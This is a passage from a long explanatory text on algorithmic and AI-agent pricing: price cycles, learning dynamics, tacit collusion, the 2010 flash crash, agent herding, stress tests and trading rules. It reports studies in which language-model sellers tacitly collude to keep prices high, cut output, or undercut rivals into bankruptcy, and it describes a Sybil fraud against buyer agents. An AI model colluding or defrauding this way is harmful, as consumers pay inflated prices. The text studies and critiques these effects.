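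*Price dynamics and quality in information markets* compared five pricing strategies, from very simple ones to one that needed perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power. Every strategy led to a stable price when buyers cared mainly about quality, but most led to large price wars that kept repeating when buyers cared mainly about price.

In a simplified example of such a cycle, two shops sell shoes that cost them $80 a pair and that 100 customers value at $120. Sixty customers have agents that buy from the cheaper shop, and the other 40 choose a shop at random. The cheaper shop therefore sells 80 pairs and the other sells 20. The shops take turns changing their prices, and each picks the price that earns it the most given its rival's current price.

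At first the shops undercut each other by $1 at a time. Once one charges $90, its rival would earn 80 × $9 = $720 by undercutting it, but $800 by charging $120 to the 20 customers who don't compare prices. The rival goes back to $120, the first shop moves to $119, and the undercutting starts again.

Customers pay about $104 on average over a full cycle. If 90 customers have agents instead of 60, prices fall as far as $83, but the average drops only to about $101 because each cycle still starts at the top price. Agents make prices much more volatile here and only slightly lower. An operator has to average over whole cycles, because with 60 agent users the average over ten price changes could be anywhere from $94 to $115.

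Quality-sensitive buyers probably stabilise prices because a small price cut wins only a few of them, whereas in the example a $1 cut wins 60 customers at once.

The cycle's average also differs from the equilibrium average. In equilibrium, both shops would pick prices at random, with particular probabilities, and customers would pay $96 on average.

### Learners that circle

Some learning programs also keep cycling, but their average choices over time approach equilibrium. Suppose a shop posts a $1 coupon in either the morning or the evening, and an agent checks once a day. If the agent picks the right time, its user gains $1 and the shop loses $1. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In equilibrium, the shop and the agent each choose morning with a probability of 50%.

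Let x be the probability that the agent checks in the morning and y the probability that the shop posts the coupon then. If both use Multiplicative Weights and adjust in very small steps,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

The agent moves towards the time when coupons are more common, and the shop moves away from the time when the agent is more likely to check. These changes keep the product x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) exactly constant. The product is 0.0625 at the equilibrium but 0.04 if the agent starts at 80% and the shop at 50%, so from that start they can never reach the equilibrium. Whenever the agent gets back to 50%, the shop is at either 20% or 80%.

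The average of y over time settles at 50%, even though y itself keeps cycling. The quantity ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 2y − 1, and it stays within fixed limits because the two sides follow a closed loop. So 2y − 1 must average zero.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that when learning programs from a wide class play a zero-sum game, almost every path their strategies can take returns as close as you like to its starting point, infinitely often. The result also holds when the two sides use different programs from the class, and in networks where many parties play zero-sum games with each other.

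### When low regret still allows high prices

Two competing sellers can both gain by charging customers more, so their game isn't zero-sum. A no-regret seller only has to earn as much as it would have with the best fixed price, which doesn't guarantee low prices.

Suppose two shops sell identical shoes that cost $80 and always charge the same markup as each other:

| Markup both shops charge | Share of rounds |
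|---|---|
| $40 | 1/8 |
| $20 | 1/8 |
| $10 | 1/4 |
| $5 | 1/2 |

The average markup is $12.50, and the shops split the customers, so each earns $6.25 per customer. A shop that always set its markup just below $40 would win all the customers in only an eighth of the rounds, so it would earn just under $5 per customer. It would earn the same with a fixed markup just below $20, $10 or $5. Neither shop has any regret, although customers pay $92.50 on average for shoes that cost the shops $80.

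But whenever a shop charges a $40 markup, a $39 markup would win all the customers and nearly double its profit. Swap regret measures how much a seller would have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that sellers with no swap regret end up with an average profit of at most one price step. Programs with only the weaker guarantee can keep prices high.

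Bichler and colleagues also ran seven standard learning programs against each other in all 28 pairings, including each program against a copy of itself. Products were identical, and the cheapest seller won all the demand. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 markets. When two copies of one program, UCB, competed, prices stayed near the maximum.

Prices may take too long to settle for long-run results like these to matter. Programs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle, or 68 years at one price change an hour. Pairs that could work out what every possible price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds.

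### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Suppose two shops sell identical shoes that cost them $80, and 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper shop. If both charge $110, they split the customers and each earns $1,500 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $109 earns $2,900 that day. If its rival charges $80 the next day before both return to $110, the first shop earns nothing on that second day. It therefore makes $2,900 over the two days instead of $3,000, so the cut isn't worth making unless the shop values tomorrow's profit at less than about 93% of today's.

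Emilio Calvano and co-authors showed in 2020 that learning programs can reach high prices by themselves. Their sellers used Q-learning, which scores each price in each situation by the profit it brings now and the profit expected later. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), such sellers can reach high prices without communicating, though how stable those prices are depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe.

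High prices may also result from poor learning. Hadfield and Koh discuss research suggesting that these programs experiment too little, and that forcing them to try more prices moves the market towards the competitive level. Financial trading programs can have the same problem. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated well-informed traders that learned to sustain collusive profits without any agreement. In one form of this collusion, aggressive trading loses money a few times by bad luck, so the programs stop doing it and never learn that it is usually profitable.

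The objections to the Q-learning results are serious. Bichler and colleagues note that later studies found that the results depend on how much the programs explore, how they are tuned, how the market works and whether the sellers use the same program. Learning can also take far more rounds than most shops will have.

However, some evidence comes from real sellers. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms around 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) reports that Assad and co-authors found adoption raised margins by about 15%. A margin is only a small part of the price. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.80, a 15% higher margin adds 1.5 cents to the price.

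Margins can rise without collusion. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed that prices can rise just because one seller reprices faster than another. Suppose two shops sell similar shoes that cost them $80 a pair. They split 100 customers evenly when their prices are equal, and each $1 difference moves five customers to the cheaper shop. Each shop's most profitable price is then $45 plus half its rival's price, the same rule as earlier, and both shops end up charging $90.

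Now suppose one shop can change its price only once a week, while the other can change its price every hour. The slow shop knows the fast one will respond to any price it sets, so it has less to gain from a low price. Its best price is $95, and the fast shop then charges $92.50. The slow shop's profit rises from $500 to about $563, the fast shop's rises from $500 to about $781, and customers pay $3.44 more on average. Neither shop threatens the other or gives up any profit to keep prices high.

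### Why language models collude in some settings and undercut in others

Language models can set sensible prices without a long training period, so the objection about training time doesn't apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether programs without the practical limits of Q-learning would also price above the competitive level, and found that language models could.

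Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to set prices. In one, adapted from Fish and co-authors, the model reads a full record of both sellers' past prices and sets a new price every round. In the other, it reads a summary of its own results and gives a set of probabilities, from which software draws the prices for the next 25 rounds. Prices stayed high when two sellers used the first method, even when their products were identical, but fell almost to cost when both used the second.

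The information given to the model seems to explain most of this difference. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, it hardly mattered whether the model named a single price or gave probabilities. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most, although results varied widely between the five runs of each version. The share of the models' written notes that discussed the rival was 96% to 99% with full histories and visible prices, but 3% to 6% with summaries and hidden prices.

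A model that is given its rival's prices can predict that cutting its own price would provoke another cut, and so not do it. If it is given only its own profits, it learns which prices sell, and these tend to be the lower ones. The model's written notes fit the prices it set here, though such notes don't always reflect how a model reaches its decision.

In one run, a model even drove up the price set by a very simple rule, which raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without a sale. From the third round, the model charged the same price as the rule, so both sold something every round and the rule kept raising its price. Both prices reached the maximum in round 21 and stayed there.

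Undercutting can be profitable too. Over 2,000 rounds, the model that read summaries earned 71% to 72% of the combined profits against four standard learning programs, mostly by pricing below them while they were still experimenting. A seller could have good reason to adopt a language model, even one that never colludes.

Most of these experiments pair identical sellers, which probably overstates how easily high prices last. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that similar language models charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when the sellers differed in patience and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more sellers or pairing a language model with a Q-learning program broke up the collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't, because one seller led and the other followed.

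The effect also appears when sellers don't set prices directly. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and the leading firms cut output enough to keep the market price above equilibrium.

### Pricing rules written by people and by models

Many online sellers still set prices with simple if-then rules, often through commercial software. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had 966 people write such rules in pairs. Participants chose a starting price and how to respond after having the lower price or losing to the rival. The rules then competed for 50 rounds. Prices could be any whole number from 2 to 10, the product cost nothing to supply, and the cheaper seller won the sale. Each pair played five times and could revise its rules between games.

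Prices mostly settled within about ten rounds, but that revealed little about their level. Hillenbrand and colleagues worked out the equilibria among all 67,068 distinct rules and found that any constant price from 2 to 10 could be an equilibrium. The final price depended heavily on the starting price.

| Who wrote the rules | Average market price |
|---|---|
| People without help | 3.43 |
| People who could ask a chatbot | 3.52 |
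| People warned about price wars | 4.13 |
| People warned and offered a one-click matching rule | 5.28 |
| Language models, in all pairings of five versions | 3.55 |
| Language models, both with extended reasoning | 5.20 |

The one-click rule started at the maximum price and then copied the rival's last price, a strategy called tit-for-tat. The software suggested this rule to both sellers, who made no recommendations to each other. When the researchers replayed people's first rules against opponents who had received no help, only about a third of the price increase remained. The rest seems to require both sellers to get the same suggestion, as they might if they used the same pricing software.

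Language models that reasoned at length also tended to choose high starting prices and tit-for-tat rules. Llama 3.3, an older model without this ability, undercut more and charged less than people did. The result for two reasoning models comes from only 15 pairs, but it is more believable because similar models set high prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments.

### What user agents change

User agents lower prices most clearly where customers would otherwise compare too little. In the example with the slow and the fast shop, suppose agents double the number of customers who switch for each $1 difference in price. All the markups halve, and the shops charge $87.50 and $86.25 instead of $95 and $92.50. The slow shop's disadvantage still raises prices, but by half as much.

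Comparing prices does little against tacit collusion. In the example where both shops charge $110, every customer already buys from the cheaper shop, and the rival's response makes a price cut unprofitable. Agents would have to make cutting more attractive or harder to punish. If they combined the orders of 1,000 users and gave them all to the cheapest shop, a shop that won at $109 would earn $14,000 more than it would by splitting the order at $110. Its rival would then have to charge $80 for ten ordinary days to make that cut unprofitable.

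Private offers to agents could also help, because rivals find it harder to respond to discounts they can't see. Hiding rivals' prices was one of the changes that lowered prices most in Bichler and colleagues' tests. But private offers also make it easier for sellers to charge each user a different price.

Real markets can behave differently from these examples. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher* reports on Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao's study of nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches. Prices fell in categories where many sellers used algorithms and shoppers considered few options. Berman and Zhao attribute this to the algorithms also learning to bid less for advertising, which lowers sellers' costs and therefore prices. User agents that consider many more options might reduce this benefit, even as they make sellers compete harder on price.

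How an agent ranks products may matter as much as how many it compares. The Foster School of Business's *When AI Algorithms Conspire* describes simulations, based partly on Expedia hotel bookings, in which the goal of the platform's recommendation system strongly affected the prices sellers' algorithms reached.

When language models act for both buyers and sellers, prices may not settle. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded in a continuous double auction, each knowing only its own reservation price. The equilibrium was six trades at $2.00.

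By the fifth round, people's prices typically differed from the competitive price of $2.00 by 3.5%. The models' prices differed by 11.7% with GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% with GPT-5.4 and 28.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 mini improved over time and eventually realised 91% of the attainable surplus. The larger GPT-5.4 realised only 36% to 67%, although its average price stayed between $1.82 and $2.13. The average price can therefore be near the competitive level even when many worthwhile trades don't happen.

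GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and waited for the other side to close the gap. Each round allowed 300 turns, about 14 per agent, and many agents ran out of turns as a result. Gode and Sunder's random programs did far better in the same type of auction because they didn't hold out for a better price. More turns might have helped GPT-5.4, but users also lose out when trading is slow.

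Struski and colleagues warn that high prices alone don't prove that language models are colluding, because models that aren't colluding may not reach the competitive price either. A market operator can get better evidence by changing one price and watching the response. For a random selection of products, it could pay one seller to cut its price by 5% for a day:

- If rivals cut their prices sharply and everyone later returns to the old price, retaliation is probably keeping prices high.
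- If rivals lose sales but don't react for weeks, they may be experimenting too little or repricing too slowly.
- If the lower price spreads and lasts after the payment ends, the old price was probably too high, and nothing except habit was holding it up.
- If the cut sets off a series of ever larger changes, the pricing rules are feeding on each other, and the operator should add price limits before it tests anything else.

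The operator should run the same test on products whose sellers can't see each other's prices. These sellers can't retaliate against a cut they don't observe, so their responses show how much of the pattern comes from the pricing programs' ordinary behavior. The operator also needs an estimate of sellers' costs, because a price that quickly returns to $90 after every disturbance could be competitive for one shoe and twice the competitive level for another.

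## Checking for crashes and sudden withdrawals

A market that works well on ordinary days can break down when something unusual happens. In a crash, the traders who normally take the other side of a trade leave within seconds, and anyone who still has to buy or sell gets a terrible price. The best-documented case happened in the United States on the afternoon of May 6, 2010.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

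The crash began in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades electronically on CME, a Chicago exchange. A mutual fund group wanted protection against a fall in its shares, so it set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The press widely named Waddell & Reed as the seller, according to CNNMoney (2010). The fund group's program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume from the previous minute, at any price.

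Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that autumn. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined the trades of every account in the E-mini. Their early results had fed into the official report, so the two accounts aren't independent. They describe the following events, in New York time:

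| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling in a market that is already nervous and short of buyers |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and CME's computers pause trading |
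| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:51 | The fund finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its earlier price |

The program's rule made it sell faster as other people traded more. According to CME Group, 73,880 contracts changed hands from 2:30 to 2:35, and 247,653 from 2:40 to 2:45. At 9% of volume, the program's target would have risen from about 1,300 contracts a minute to nearly 4,500.

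Some of that volume came from the program's own contracts passing from one fast trader to the next. As a simplified example, suppose other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands n times within the minute. The program's sales then settle at

0.09B / (1 − 0.09n) contracts a minute.

If B is 14,000 and each contract changes hands once, the program sells about 1,400 a minute. If each changes hands six times, it sells about 2,700 a minute. If each changes hands twelve times, its sales grow without limit, even though no new buyer has arrived.

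Fast traders couldn't have absorbed an order of this size. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 very active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. On the day of the crash and the three days before it, these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

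Little buying interest remained in the last half-second. According to a CME letter that the SEC published, the index future lost 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in that time on sales of only 1,100 contracts. It fell the final 6 points in five milliseconds, as the decline triggered customers' stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 points to 6.5.

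During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. CME Group later testified that the market reopened at about 1,056.50 and then rose more than 40 points. The fund sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, as the price recovered. This was more than it had sold before the pause, but the market could absorb the sales more easily because buyers had returned.

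By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had bought many of the contracts and probably sold shares at the same time. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining buy orders were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers never expected anyone to accept.

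### The dispute over causes

CME denied that one customer had caused the crash. In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the fund's orders legitimate and said they made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of volume while the fund was selling. Share of volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when fast traders pass the same contracts around, because the fund wanted to sell without buying back and the fast traders didn't want to hold the contracts it sold.

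Eric Hunsader, who ran a market-data firm, told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that a separate sale of 3,000 contracts had set off enough price updates to overload data systems. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, emphasize that arbitrage between trading venues broke down, which left a large seller dependent on the buyers in one venue. They told INSEAD Knowledge that the first shares whose prices diverged between venues were also the first to crash.

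The speed of the selling seems to have mattered as well as its size. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compared the price falls in five crashes with the predictions of a formula for how far large orders normally move prices. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted, while the 1929 fall, when people sold more slowly, was smaller than predicted.

Prosecutors later said that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near London, had contributed to the 2010 flash crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). Spoofing means placing orders that you intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao helped prosecutors identify other cheats and received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets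 no jail for spoofing* (2020).

His guilty plea doesn't establish how much the spoofing moved the price. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and thought the data fitted the regulators' account. That account remains the most convincing explanation of the fall in the E-mini, while the breakdown between venues helps explain why individual shares fell so much further.

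### Conditions that can recur

Four features of that afternoon could also appear in a market of user agents and seller algorithms:

- Some orders ignored the price. A user agent with instructions to restock an item "whatever it costs" would behave in the same way.
- Many programs responded alike, so each sale prompted others. Thousands of agents built on one model could do this after reading the same message.
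- Those who supplied liquidity could leave whenever they liked. A shop can likewise stop quoting prices to agents or close its gateway.
- Arbitrage carried the selling into other markets. Price-matching rules could do the same between shops.

These features came together again on October 10, 2025, when President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. Many cryptocurrency traders had borrowed to buy, and exchanges automatically close such positions at whatever price is available once the collateral runs short. They closed about $19 billion of positions within a day, and market makers pulled back. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance but hardly moved on some other venues. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, so the drop there led to more forced sales. Unlike in 2010, real news started the crash, and prices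 didn't return to their earlier level within the hour.

### Customers who all leave at once

Banks and suppliers face a similar risk from what the legal scholar Rory Van Loo calls "hyperswitching". If automated assistants make switching effortless, they could move so many customers at once that a company fails before it can adjust, even though each customer only wanted a better deal.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and keeps $1 billion in cash. One assistant manages $2 billion of the deposits and finds a rival bank that pays more interest. If the $2 billion leaves over 100 days, the bank loses $20 million a day and can probably cover it from new deposits and loan repayments. If it leaves in one day, the bank has to sell long-term assets quickly, perhaps at a heavy loss.

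Large numbers of customers can already leave a company within a day without AI agents. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it first. Over 90% of the deposits had no government insurance, and many depositors were start-ups that took advice from the same investors.

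This bank run supports Van Loo's argument about speed, but not the idea that ordinary households will withdraw their money together. Insured savers had little reason to withdraw, and most people leave their money where it is even when a rival pays more. Agents could change that habit, because a higher rate still appeals to insured savers.

Several obstacles would still slow agents down. A new bank has to check the customer's identity, many banks limit daily transfers, and the customer may have to redirect her salary and bill payments. An electricity supplier needs time to register new customers and buy power for them. People also still delegate few decisions to agents. Businesses with large uninsured balances seem a more immediate risk, especially if many of them use the same cash-management agent.

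#### Why shared models matter

Suppose 10,000 user agents receive a false report that a shop has gone bankrupt, and each has a 5% chance of cancelling its orders as a result. On average, 500 agents cancel. If their mistakes are independent, the number will nearly always be between 450 and 550. If all the agents share one model and respond identically, there is a 95% chance that none cancels and a 5% chance that all 10,000 do.

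Real agents fall somewhere in between, because their users' instructions differ. For n agents that each err with probability p, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the share that errs is

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)) ).

With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, the standard deviation in the example rises from 22 agents to about 690. Adding more agents hardly reduces it relative to the size of the market, so a large market isn't necessarily diverse. Different models can also fail together if they rely on the same source. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, which set off a brief crash in share prices.

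### Price wars in Agent Bazaar

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether language models can cause a collapse by themselves. In its first market, five firms run by the same model sold an identical product for 365 simulated days. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. Each firm started with $500, paid $1 per unit, and had $2 of daily overhead. A firm whose cash fell below zero left the market permanently.

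When customers compared three firms, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

With the first two models, firms undercut each other until most had failed, and the survivors then charged customers much more.

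The rules also made survival difficult. Each firm paid a 5% tax on its cash in every period, so a firm that sold exactly at cost would run out of money after 51 days, compared with about 250 without the tax. If the five firms shared the customers equally, each would sell six units a day and need to charge $1.33 per unit to cover its overhead. A firm could therefore fail without selling below its unit cost.

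Karten and colleagues also told some firms, which they call "stabilizing firms", to keep their price above cost whatever their rivals did. With three stabilizing firms out of five, between 13% and 20% of firms went bankrupt for all three models when each customer saw only one firm. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT firms went bankrupt. The GPT figure was higher than with no stabilizing firms, although Karten and colleagues say the measure reduces bankruptcies across all models. Each setting had only three runs, so the increase may be due to chance.

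When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had the stabilizing instruction. Karten and colleagues conclude that showing consumers more prices intensifies undercutting. Another likely reason is that the five products are identical, so the cheapest firm can win every customer and leave the others with overhead and unsold stock. Real products differ, and new sellers can enter when prices rise, so this result isn't a good reason to stop user agents from comparing shops.

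The price war in Agent Bazaar is closer to ruinous competition that ends in a monopoly than to the 2010 flash crash, to which Karten and colleagues compare it. In 2010, prices fell because buyers disappeared, then recovered within half an hour. In Agent Bazaar, customers kept coming, but sellers cut prices to compete for them, and the failed firms never returned. The simulation also has no order book and no sudden shock. Users should still worry about the resulting monopoly.

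#### One seller with many names

In the second market, twelve buyer agents could buy used cars from twelve seller identities over 50 rounds. One dishonest seller controlled three, six or nine of these identities and advertised poor cars as good ones. Using many false identities like this is called a Sybil attack. When buyers' ratings of one identity fell below 30% positive, the seller replaced it with a new one that started at 80%.

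With three false identities, the dishonest seller took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, so buyers still avoided most of the fraud, but they made only about six bids per round instead of ten. Karten and colleagues attribute this to suspicion, although there were also fewer honest sellers. When half the identities were false, telling buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation cut the fraudulent share of revenue by roughly 30%. Buyers then came close to breaking even on average, instead of losing heavily.

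#### Training as a remedy

Karten and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning against fixed copies of itself, making the task harder as the model improved. In the price-war market, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Among untrained rivals, 68% survived alongside the trained firms, compared with none before. In the car market, the trained buyer detected 92% of the fraud, up from 88%.

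The trained model ranked first of 20 on the study's "Economic Alignment Score", with 0.79 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. The score combines stability, fraud detection, profit and a "welfare" component that measures the share of firms surviving. It doesn't measure what customers gain from low prices, so a cartel that never cheated anyone could score very well.

The trained firms held their price near $2.00, twice the unit cost. With sales shared equally, that margin is three times what they need to cover overhead. The price may be better for users than a monopoly price of $3.42, but it resembles the steady high prices that make tacit collusion harmful. A market operator who wants to use such training should include users' surplus in the reward, and should test the trained firms against rivals that keep learning, which Karten and colleagues didn't do.

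### Traders that learn from each other

Learning programs can also make prices less stable without going bankrupt. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper by Goldstein published by the European Central Bank, describes simulations in which several trading programs could plan ahead. When good news raised an asset's value, the programs bought enough to push the price above that value, and trend-following traders joined in. The programs then sold at a profit as the price fell back to it. They coordinated their buying and selling without communicating.

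Goldstein considers such results credible because a program has no information about whether it is in an experiment. But the simulated market may differ from a real one. The programs profited from trend-followers who kept falling for the same pattern, and real trend-followers might stop. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a related concern in 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock.

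A regulator who watches only volatility could miss such feedback. In Aldridge's model, each price change combines random news with a push from traders, and volatility and trading volume are the same whether traders push in the direction of the last move or equally hard against it. When the push is as large as a typical piece of news and traders follow the last move, a fall has an 84% chance of being followed by another, and falls last 6.3 periods on average. If traders push against the last move, the chance is 16% and falls last 1.2 periods.

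Counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row can distinguish them. By Aldridge's formula, 27 price changes are enough for 95% confidence in this example, but it takes about 2,700 if the traders' push is a tenth as strong.

The model also predicts that market makers leave suddenly and return late. In one example, they withdraw when trend-followers' capital rises above 0.51 units and come back only when it falls below 0.21. Real data have not confirmed this so far. Hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies showed no clear net feedback, and their bad hours clustered mainly because volatile periods cluster.

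### A stress test

A market operator can look for these weaknesses in a simulated copy of the market before a real shock finds them. A test with 10,000 user agents and ten shops could work like this:

1. Run the copy on an ordinary day and record its prices, orders and stock. Start every later run from the same saved state and random events, as Huang and Xiao did.
2. Give all the agents the same shock at the same moment, such as a false report that the largest shop has stopped delivering. In another run, spread the report over a day to see how much of the damage comes from simultaneous reactions.
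3. Have 10%, 50% and then all of the user agents share one model, while the sellers use a mixture. Then repeat this with shared models among the sellers and a mixture among the buyers.
4. Repeat the worst cases with price matching between shops switched off, and with a firm price limit for every agent. This shows whether links between shops or orders that ignore price are to blame.
5. Increase the shock in small steps, then reduce it again. A sudden collapse after a small step reveals a threshold, and sellers who stay away when the shock shrinks may need help to return.

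The operator should compare each run with the undisturbed copy on at least four measures:

| Measure | How to compute it | In 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Quantity available within 5% of the price before the shock | E-mini buy orders of all prices fell below 1% of the morning's level |
| Recovery time | Time until both price and depth return to their range in undisturbed runs | The E-mini's price took about 23 minutes after the pause |
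| Exits | Share of sellers and agents that stop trading, and how many return | Fast traders' share of volume fell from 34% to 29% |
| Spread to other products | Number of other products whose prices move abnormally | More than 300 shares and funds had extreme trades |

A shop's depth is the stock it will sell to agents, so a listing counts as zero depth if it shows a price but the shop rejects the order. The operator should also record what users paid or lost, because prices can recover after users have bought at the worst moment.

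Crashes are rare, so a few runs without one are weak evidence of stability. After three runs with no crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a crash is still 63% per run. After a hundred, it is about 3%.

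## Choosing trading rules

When a test reveals a fault, a market operator can often fix it by changing the trading rules, without waiting for every agent to improve. But each rule fixes a particular fault. For example, a delay that stops sniping won't lower shoe prices in a market where three shops all overcharge.

| Fault | Rule that treats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny lead in speed decides who gains | Batch auctions, or delays that protect quoted prices | Waiting, and less frequent prices |
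| Others trade ahead of a visible order | Sealed orders that settle at one price | Trust in whoever unseals them |
| Prices run away within seconds | Price bands and halts | A possible rush to trade before the halt |
| Agents take the first offer | A fixed window for collecting offers | A short wait |
| One seller reprices faster than its rivals | Limits on how often prices can change | Slower response to costs and stock |
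| Scalpers' programs grab scarce appointments | Batched applications and a random draw | Identity checks |

### One price for the whole batch

A frequent batch auction collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and clears them together at the single price that lets the most shares trade. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed it to stop sniping.

Suppose news has just raised a share's value to $10.10, and a slow market maker hasn't yet cancelled an offer to sell 100 shares at $10.02. A second seller offers 100 shares at $10.09, and a third offers 200 at $10.12. The fastest trading firm bids $10.06 for 200 shares within 10 microseconds of the news. A second firm bids $10.09 for 100 shares a millisecond later, and a third bids $10.10 for 100 shares just before the interval ends.

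| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.02 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| $10.06 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| $10.09 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.10 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| $10.12 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The auction clears at $10.09. The two slower firms each get 100 shares and the fastest gets none, because it bid too little. In a continuous market, the fastest firm would have bought the market maker's 100 shares at $10.02 and gained $8. In the auction, the market maker loses $1 instead of $8, because rival bidders pushed the price close to $10.10. If the market maker had cancelled at any point in the interval, it would have lost nothing.

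Speed still matters when news arrives so late in an interval that only the faster firm can react. If one firm is faster by d and the interval lasts T, this happens for a fraction d/T of news events. A lead of 10 microseconds in an interval of a tenth of a second matters for one news event in 10,000, so few firms would pay much for it.

The interval between batch auctions can be too short. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020) shows that when auctions are very frequent, a fast trader is more likely to be alone in a batch and can then exploit its information without competition. Even so, fast traders gain less in the model's batch auctions than in continuous trading.

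Long intervals also have drawbacks, because nobody can trade between auctions and prices can go out of date. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) objects that traders can't see firm quotes beforehand and don't know whether an order will go through until the batch ends. It also points out that if the exchange divides scarce shares in proportion to order size, traders have a reason to ask for more than they want.

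### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The largest field test went in the opposite direction, from batch to continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange cleared orders in batches about every five seconds until March 23, 2020, when it switched all shares at once. Two studies of the switch reached opposite conclusions.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100 largest companies, matched with Korean shares | All Taiwanese shares, with Hong Kong as the benchmark |
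| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down slightly |
| Quantity on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled over five price levels |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) also separates two parts of the trading cost. Market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose by 36%, as the theory of sniping predicts. The rest of the cost, which covers market makers' other expenses and their profit, fell by 11%, perhaps because they could adjust their holdings at any moment. In frequently traded shares, the rise outweighed the fall and trading became more expensive. In the least traded third of the sample, the two effects cancelled out.

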